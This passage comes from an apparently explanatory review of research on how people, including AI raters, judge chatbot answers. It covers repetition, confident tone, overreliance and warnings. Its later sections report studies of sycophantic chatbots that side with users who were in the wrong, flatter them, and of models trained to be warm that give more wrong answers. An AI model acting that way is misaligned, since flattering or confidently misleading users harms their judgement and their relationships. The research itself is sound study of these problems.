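Shechter and Klauer therefore wrote falsehoods that were much less plausible than the usual ones and tested them on 198 people. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (0.37 of a standard deviation), followed by plausible falsehoods (0.25) and implausible falsehoods (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well, but the ease-first model did not, even when the researchers let ease work differently for implausible statements.

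In a second experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a cue before each statement. For example, before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some learned that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not, and others saw an irrelevant fact. Helpful cues made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not detectably change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the answers better, although this time they differed significantly from both models' predictions. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which neither model predicts.

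The first experiment is the better evidence that strong knowledge limits the effect. But even there, repetition had a small but statistically significant influence on how people judged statements that almost anyone should reject.

Shechter and Klauer also question how well Fazio's participants knew the facts. A 60% pass rate is a lenient standard, and picking the right answer from two versions is easier than spotting a falsehood shown alone. Similarly, an AI rater who sees "70 °C" and "85 °C" side by side may recognise the correct boiling point of water on Everest, yet fail to recall it when she reads only the wrong figure.

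### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.57 of a standard deviation before any correction (*Supplementary Information*). But small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. To correct for this, the researchers modelled how the reported effect changes with a study's precision, and estimated that a perfectly precise study would find an average effect of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

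That figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Many studies had not reported all the necessary statistics, so the researchers had to assume values for the missing ones, and other reasonable assumptions give averages from 0.35 to 0.44. The correction is also less reliable when results vary as much as they do here. Still, a small to moderate effect seems secure.

Repetition raised ratings of true statements by 0.46 and of false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to become more willing to judge familiar statements true, while still telling true from false about as well as before. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which the effect persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate, and others in which it did not depend on cognitive ability. Paying raters bonuses for accuracy or screening them with aptitude tests may therefore do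 little to protect them from the effect.

What people did when they first met a statement mattered a good deal more:

| Condition | Average effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard the statements | 0.47 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| They judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
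| A sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 |

The effect among people who had judged truth from the start was not reliably different from zero. The negative figure in the last row means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, which is reasonable if they remembered the statements were false.

Some ways of marking statements as false reduced the effect of repetition more than others. The effect was −0.90 when researchers told people which statements were false after they had read the whole list, and −0.58 when they did so straight after each judgment. It was −0.21 when people could tell that a statement was false from its unreliable source, about zero with phrases such as "it is unlikely that", and 0.27 with labels. Some of these averages rest on very few results, only two for immediate feedback and five for labels, but they suggest that correcting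 individual statements can more than cancel the effect of repetition.

General warnings looked much weaker. The effect was 0.34 in studies that told participants before the first reading that some statements were false, and 0.44 in studies that did not. This difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for other features of the studies. Warnings before the final ratings made no difference either (0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without).

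These comparisons are weak evidence of how well a warning can work. Studies that give warnings may differ from other studies in many ways, and more than 40% of the results could not be classified because the instructions were unclear. In an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues (2020), a warning before the first reading substantially reduced the effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* also cites Jalbert's work as showing that the effect is far larger when participants do not know how many of the statements are true. Ye and colleagues also left out experiments on ways to reduce the effect, so their averages don't cover warnings about repetition itself.

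### Warning people about repetition

In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) warned participants by explaining the illusory truth effect and asking them to prevent it. In their first experiment, they also suggested that participants consider whether each statement had appeared earlier. The warning did not significantly reduce the effect.

Many participants did not follow the advice. Of the 31 who described what they did, only 17 considered whether they had seen the statement before. Seven relied on plausibility or background knowledge, three thought for longer, two gave neutral ratings and two used no particular strategy.

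For the second experiment, the researchers added questions to check that participants had understood the warning, and reminded them of it. This time the effect was smaller in the warned group but did not disappear. Participants showed no sign of overcorrecting by rating repeated statements too low. Of the 73 participants who described a strategy, 26 considered repetition and 32 tried to rely only on knowledge, logic or plausibility.

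The checks and reminders may explain the better result, but the second experiment also seems to have had more than twice as many warned participants, which made a modest reduction easier to detect. Some of the bias remained even though these participants knew about it and its direction and wanted to avoid it. As Wilson and Brekke's account would suggest, they could not tell how much to correct for it.

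Wording can also help a little. In *“Questioning” the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that the effect was weaker, but still present, when people first processed claims as questions.

### Judging accuracy at first reading

The most effective remedy that needs no outside information is to have people judge whether a statement is true when they first see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues compared this with ordinary reading in two large experiments (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 2025).

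In the first, 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands. Labels marked some as advertising and others as the findings of scientific studies, while the rest had no label. After doing some arithmetic, participants rated the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. They gave the repeated statements higher ratings, and the effect was large, at 0.23 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The labels made no significant difference to the ratings, even though the word "Advertising" had appeared in large white letters on bright red. It also didn't matter whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the first list.

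The second experiment, with 519 new participants, was the same except that participants also rated each statement's truth when they first read it. This time, repeated and new statements received similar ratings. The difference was below 0.01 on the same measure and not statistically significant, even though the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.02.

One possible reason is that people remember their first verdict and use it instead of the feeling of ease. The second experiment offers some support for this, because participants rated advertising claims lower at first reading and still rated them slightly lower later. If people do rely on memory, the protection should fade as they forget. It does seem to fade, since the effect of repetition returned after a week in an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014).

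Removing the effect also does not necessarily make people accurate. Someone who accepts a falsehood at first reading may later remember having accepted it. Bell and colleagues did not measure how well people told true claims from false ones, and the brands were fictional, so nobody could know whether the claims were true.

### Repetition in chatbot answers

Annotators are fairly well placed to resist this effect, because they usually read an answer once and, if they are scoring accuracy, judge its truth straight away. An ordinary user who reads a reply for information and then clicks "like" is closer to Bell's first group, who only read the statements.

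Raters may still see the same claim several times. A rater comparing four replies to the question about Everest, three of which give 85 °C, will have read that figure three times before she decides. Different wording may not prevent the effect. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.63 for paraphrased statements and 0.36 for exact repetitions, though only 16 results involved paraphrases and the difference was not statistically significant. Three matching replies can also be evidence if the chatbot is more consistent when it is right, so the rater would sometimes be right to give them some weight.

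Nobody appears to have tested whether repetition across AI answers sways the people who rate them. The closest experiments use language models as the raters. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an illusory truth experiment designed for both people and GPT-3, an early language model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested four models and found a different pattern in each, so one model's response to repetition does not reliably predict another's, let alone a person's.

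Good writing can make an answer easy to read the first time. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies the fluency account to this kind of ease, arguing that readers still trust polished text as if it were hard to produce, although chatbots now make it easy. The remedies for repetition may not work here. A rater who knows about the illusory truth effect can ask herself whether she has seen a claim before, but when an answer is easy to read because it is well written, she has no earlier encounter to discount. Its clarity may even be a fair reason to trust it.

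## Assertive and well-written answers that are wrong

Good writing is a weaker clue to the truth when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that language models tend to write fluently and confidently by default, even when the content is made up, and that they do not reliably indicate uncertainty. A rater who relies on tone may therefore miss errors. Researchers have to change the tone and count the errors themselves to find out how many raters miss because of it.

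### Changing the tone of an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, seem to have been the first to do this with language model outputs. They asked five models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some versions of the requests included an instruction to write cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Others asked for very simple or very complex language, and a baseline version had no instruction about style. Raters saw the requests and the answers but not the style instructions.

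This produced 1,500 answers. One group of raters scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. A change of tone might also change how many errors a model actually makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their own verdicts as the standard. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the authors | Gap |
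|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 points |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 points |

As the answers became more assertive, the authors found more factual errors in them and the raters found fewer. The raters found factual errors more than half as often as the authors did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The gap also grew, from 6 to 17 points, for errors in which the answer misrepresented something in the request.

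There was no sign that complex language, such as long words and technical terms, also made errors harder to spot. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

The authors' verdicts are an imperfect standard. The authors were not specialists in the subjects of the answers. They also knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive answer, so they may have checked those answers more closely for errors. The error rates they found seem to rest on only 50 to 60 answers for each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

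The way the researchers combined verdicts may also have widened the gap. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, they kept the most common verdict among four raters, so an error that only one rater noticed would not count. But if the true error rate was the same for every tone, raters would still have found fault with cautious answers three times as often as with authoritative ones.

Nobody had warned these raters about tone, but they did have instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay worked out at more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look up facts, since the rater had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

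Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores, at 0.68, and complexity somewhat less so, at 0.53. These correlations don't show what caused what. Raters may like answers because they sound sure, or good answers may come across as more assertive. The hidden instructions are a better test and suggest a smaller effect. Asking for an authoritative tone raised quality scores only slightly. Asking for a cautious tone lowered scores more, but it also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalise refusals heavily.

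One of the five models, Llama 2, had gone through full RLHF, and raters found it more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that training on ratings raises assertiveness faster than quality, but they treat it as preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

### Marking down facts for irrelevance

The earlier experiment, with 900 answers, tested whether raters can judge different qualities separately. Some pairs contained an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are no more likely to be wrong. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and more internal contradictions in it. The instructions had told them that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

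This looks like a reverse halo effect, though part of it may have a reasonable explanation. A rater who reads a summary of the wrong news article can't compare it with the right one, and may count the mismatch as a factual error. But that would not explain why she also thinks the summary contradicts itself.

Hosking and colleagues also found that, of the kinds of error they studied, refusing the request lowered other raters' overall scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Raters who had first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that people who judged accuracy from the start were better protected against the effect of repetition.

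### Factual errors against bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) set style against truth more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, for example correctly, with invented facts, or in a learner's English with grammatical mistakes. They then edited the answers by hand where necessary. In one answer with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress included ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

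Raters compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. Elo is a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The crowd raters were 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
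| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 100 words, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

If ties count as half a win, these ratings imply that a correct but ungrammatical answer would beat one with major factual errors 78% of the time among experts but only 49% among the crowd. A short correct answer would beat the one with major errors 69% of the time among experts and 42% among the crowd.

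The crowd workers paid some attention to the answers, but more to length than to accuracy. They took 121 points off a correct answer for being half as long and only 66 off an answer with major factual errors, while the experts took off 133 for length and 270 for errors. Random clicking would explain why the workers' ratings lay close together and why their choices agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would predict, but it would have shrunk all the differences alike.

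The experts' figures are less precise because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They were well-educated readers rather than specialists and spent about two minutes on each pair, so their advantage may have come from care as much as from knowledge. Asking the crowd to score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language did not significantly improve its judgments.

### Wrong advice from newer models

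Studies of newer models have mostly looked at whether people accept wrong answers, without varying the tone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They agreed with 33 of its 34 correct answers, with an average confidence of 5.97. The numbers are small, but participants do not seem to have felt less sure when they were wrong.

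Expertise helps a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without explaining it, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

The largest of these studies is a preprint by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. It stated, for instance, that Monica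 drives a 2007 Fiat 500, when her car is a Toyota Aygo. (Stronger models often answered the other five questions correctly.)

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined only 3% of the time. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people who were not paid for accuracy were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI.

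Ignorance explains part of this, since someone who has never seen the film has little reason to doubt the Fiat. But ignorance can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the people without AI were no better informed. The AI must have led some participants away from correct answers they would have given on their own.

Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less when they had the choice. Their accuracy with AI rose to 14–17%, still well below that of people who had no AI.

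None of the experiments had a condition where participants learned that the AI was unreliable, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how models fail would help. The experiments also compared having advice with having none, so they don't show how much of the effect came from confident wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research on wording, which found that users were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the exact phrase.

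### Teaching people that chatbots make mistakes

Teaching people how chatbots work and why they make things up is a longer form of general warning.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The text, which took about four minutes to read, explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips for using it. A control group read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

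| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but the second was. The group averages correspond to a discernment (d′) of about 0.37 for students who read the full text and 0.73 for those who didn't. Reading the full text seems to have made students stricter without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

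Each group had fewer than 20 students, though, so the experiment could have missed any reduction in errors that wasn't very large. It is also doubtful that the text taught its main lesson, because students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

Other attempts to make people generally more suspicious have had similar results. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments by its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did. Their trust in AI fell by 0.43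 points, only slightly more than the 0.37-point fall in the control group.

Puppart and Aru cite two short texts that worked. The first, a brief warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data, significantly reduced reliance on the system's wrong advice in an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021). It had the advantage of showing people when to be suspicious. The second, a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023), reduced both kinds of mistake.

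Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. A control group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems.

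Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting an inadequate prompt, the pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should. Their own final answers were only modestly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

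These pupils had become more selective, whereas Puppart and Aru's students had mostly become more suspicious. But the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's, because the timetable determined which whole classes attended the workshop, and the analysis of 116 pupils leaves out 27 who attended but missed the later session. The workshop pupils' d′ for telling good prompts from inadequate ones was higher than the control group's, but not significantly.

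The two studies also tested different skills. A prompt that leaves out half of the problem tends to produce a vague or incomplete answer, and the pupils had the full problem on paper to compare it with. For their study, Puppart and Aru chose wrong recommendations that looked trustworthy at first. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so its success is weak evidence of how they would handle a fluent answer that is complete, relevant and false.

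### Checking answers and learning the truth

People often don't check an answer even when they could. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI, in which only 14 said they always verify its answers and 39 said they never do. One interviewee said she would click on a source but, if she was in a rush, would probably not do the extra work of checking it.

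Warren and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn the truth without having to look for it. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of the correct 100 mg. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw sources or a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence claiming that experts agree. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

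Participants first rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence cue, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers with a high-confidence cue also averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. Both effects were small, but the cue, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right, affected ratings as much as correctness did.

The next screen told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the kind of cue they had seen no longer had a statistically significant effect on their trust in the chatbot or their overall impression of it. Whether the answer was right now made a difference of almost two standard deviations to their trust. Trust also fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence cue than among those who had seen a low-confidence one, as one would expect if the cue had raised their trust at first and then lost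 its influence.

This is encouraging evidence for item-level correction, but it doesn't prove that the influence disappears completely. The statistic for the cue's effect on trust fell from 3.38 to 1.77. Chance alone would give about 1, so a very small effect may have remained. The test compared kinds of cue, such as labels and percentages, and each kind combined high and low confidence. Participants also rated the answer's accuracy only before they learned the truth, so they never had to score the accuracy of an answer they already knew was wrong, as the rater in the Everest example does.

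Corrections can also influence how people treat later answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. All participants read that the assistant might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Over the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

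In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. If it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of participants switched to its answer. If it had been right in half of them, 80% switched, and if it had been wrong in all of them, 61% did. The corrections reduced switching, but the researchers estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance, so even an assistant that had always been wrong was persuasive.

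These participants knew about the assistant's record. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 on average. With only two options, the sensible way to use an assistant that is always wrong is to choose the other answer. But they had more reason to listen than this suggests, because they had felt especially unsure about the fifth question. In the fourth conversation, about a question they had felt sure of, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant gave in.

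A second experiment was the same except that it left out the corrections. Without them, people no longer relied more on an always-right assistant than on an always-wrong one. Across the experiments, they adopted the always-wrong assistant's answers 48% of the time and the always-right assistant's answers 38% of the time. Annotators are in much the same position if they have read a warning about errors but never learn which of the answers they approved were wrong.

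## Friendly and flattering chatbots, and what a warning changes

People can take a chatbot's friendly tone as a sign that it is reliable, even though friendliness implies nothing about accuracy. A confident tone does imply that an answer is right, even when it is wrong. Flattery can go further and change how people judge their own behaviour.

### Friendly chatbots and false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people more willing to believe false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

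Participants found the false answers more credible when the style was more conversational, even if the content was absurd. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people usually assume machines are mechanical and cannot detect emotions or make subjective judgments. A chatty reply seems to keep this assumption from coming to mind.

The researchers also varied whether participants were warned about false answers or could check them. One group saw a small icon with a general warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button to find out whether evidence supported the answer, and a third had to click it before continuing. A fourth group had no icon or button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help*, a Penn State University news article, that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who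 saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

People who choose to check an answer may have been more suspicious of it to begin with, so an optional button can look more effective than it is. A compulsory check avoids this problem, because everyone has to click. But all the answers in the experiment were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The results can't show whether participants got better at telling true answers from false ones or just became less trusting of all answers.

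### Warm chatbots that make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that making chatbots friendlier made them less accurate, so friendliness is not a good reason to trust a chatbot more.

They rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Finally, they asked the original and warmer models questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

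The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points.) The difference was 4.9 points for trivia and 8.6 for medicine. It also depended on what else the user had written:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 points |
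| A statement that the user was sad | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Most of the warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, which suggests that their general ability had not declined. The researchers had expected warm models to make more errors because models learn from text written by people, who often avoid contradicting others when they want to seem warm.

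A rater who compared one of these warm models with its original version, and took friendliness as a sign of accuracy, would tend to prefer the less accurate model. This would be worse than the Everest example, where the confident and hesitant replies contained the same error. It is less clear whether the friendlier of two answers from the same chatbot is also likely to be less accurate, because the researchers compared models rather than single answers. They also did not test whether people trusted the warm models more.

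### Compliments that seem insincere

Friendliness can also make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot either to side with the participant's opinion or to keep presenting both sides, and either to compliment the participant, as in "That's an excellent point!", or to stay neutral and professional.

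Afterwards, participants rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial or insincere, or seemed to be pretending in order to please them. The researchers turned these answers into an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| | Presented both sides | Sided with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Participants found a neutral chatbot more authentic when it took their side, but a complimentary one less authentic when it did so. People may accept one compliment or sign of agreement as sincere but begin to suspect a strategy when a chatbot keeps offering both. Some of these participants seem to have noticed the flattery, though none had been warned about it.

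Participants who found the chatbot less authentic also trusted it less. Sun and Wang conclude from this that compliments combined with agreement reduce trust. The evidence is indirect, because they measured authenticity and trust at the same time, and people who distrusted the chatbot for other reasons may have called it insincere. However, compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a person, and agreement made people less irritated with it. Participants who saw it as more like a person, or who were less irritated with it, trusted its competence more.

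The experiment's compliments also made little difference to how complimentary participants found the chatbot. They rated the complimentary version 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral version 4.81. If the pattern is real, suspicion protects people best against obvious flattery, and a chatbot that quietly agrees with them will not make them suspicious.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them without good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured whether chatbots agree with false claims, take the user's side in personal conflicts, support the user's politics, or fail to question how the user has described a situation.

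Personal conflicts are particularly hard to judge because the user can't look up whether she was in the right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

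The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their actions, or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people. They also found that one conversation made people less willing to repair the relationship.

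People may expect some validation and mark down a chatbot that withholds it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But they did not rate the sycophantic chatbots significantly higher than an ordinary one.

### A warning above the chat

Legislators are considering labels that would warn people about chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several. The procedure was much the same as in Cheng and colleagues, with 2,610 people who each discussed a conflict of their own, but this time everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them.

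One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The impact banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything. The other two lowered people's opinion of the chatbot:

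| Opinion of the chatbot | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |

These figures are in standard deviations, and all are statistically significant. The impact banner also lowered ratings of answer quality by 0.14. But none of the banners significantly changed how far participants thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

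A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that a warning has no effect, so the researchers decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 standard deviations would count as negligible. An improvement of 0.15 would put the average person who saw a label at about the 56th percentile of those who didn't. They would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.15. If the whole interval lay above zero, they would conclude that the label had helped.

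In the next table, a positive number means a banner reduced the chatbot's influence, making people less sure they were right or more willing to make amends.

| Banner and outcome | Improvement | 95% confidence interval | Result by the 0.15 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, being in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Inconclusive |
| Basic, making amends | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful effect |
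| Sycophancy, being in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Sycophancy, making amends | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Impact, being in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Impact, making amends | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful effect |

Only one of the four tests of an explicit warning about sycophancy therefore meets the researchers' own standard for no meaningful effect. The intervals extend about 0.11 either side of each estimate, so a banner could meet the standard only if its estimated improvement was below about 0.04. The results don't rule out a small benefit like the one of about 0.19 that Axt, Casola and Nosek found when they named a bias on the honour-society task.

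The results do rule out a large effect. The earlier live experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the influence that the warnings could have removed. Its confidence intervals imply that the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more in the right by about 0.6 of a standard deviation and less willing to make amends by about 0.26. By those figures, the two explicit warnings removed about an eighth of the first effect, with an upper limit of about a third. For willingness to make amends, the upper limit is about a third for the impact banner and about two-thirds for the sycophancy banner. These shares are approximate because they combine two experiments, and Ibrahim and colleagues had no group that talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot.

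The title also overstates the contrast between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them. The sycophancy banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08. These drops are nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The analysis compared each banner with no banner, one outcome at a time, and did not test whether opinions changed more than influence did. The contrast is clearest between moral trust, which fell by 0.16 to 0.18, and willingness to make amends, which hardly changed.

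### Why influence may outlast trust

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects what people think of the chatbot when they stop to consider it, while flattery may work by making people feel understood. Neither explicit warning made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for. For example, a woman who has just described an argument with her sister may accept that the chatbot would have supported her whatever she had done, and still feel better about her side of it.

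Research on human flattery supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010) as evidence that flattery can still influence people's behaviour after they recognise it as insincere. Chan and Sengupta propose that people can hold two attitudes to the flatterer at once, a considered one that discounts the compliment and a more automatic one that doesn't. If a researcher asked them how much they trusted a chatbot, they would report the considered attitude.

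People may also accept a warning in general but think it doesn't apply to them, like the students who accepted Nisbett and Wilson's account of the halo effect. Because the banner warned that the chatbot *may* agree with people when they are wrong, each of them could easily decide that in this case it agreed because they were right.

Others may never have read the banner. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which a label on a short text about nutrition made little difference to how people rated it. Only about 42% of those shown the label reported that the text had mentioned a source. The banners in the sycophancy experiment stayed on the screen throughout, and trust fell, so some people did read them. But if only half did, the effect on those readers would be about twice the average effect.

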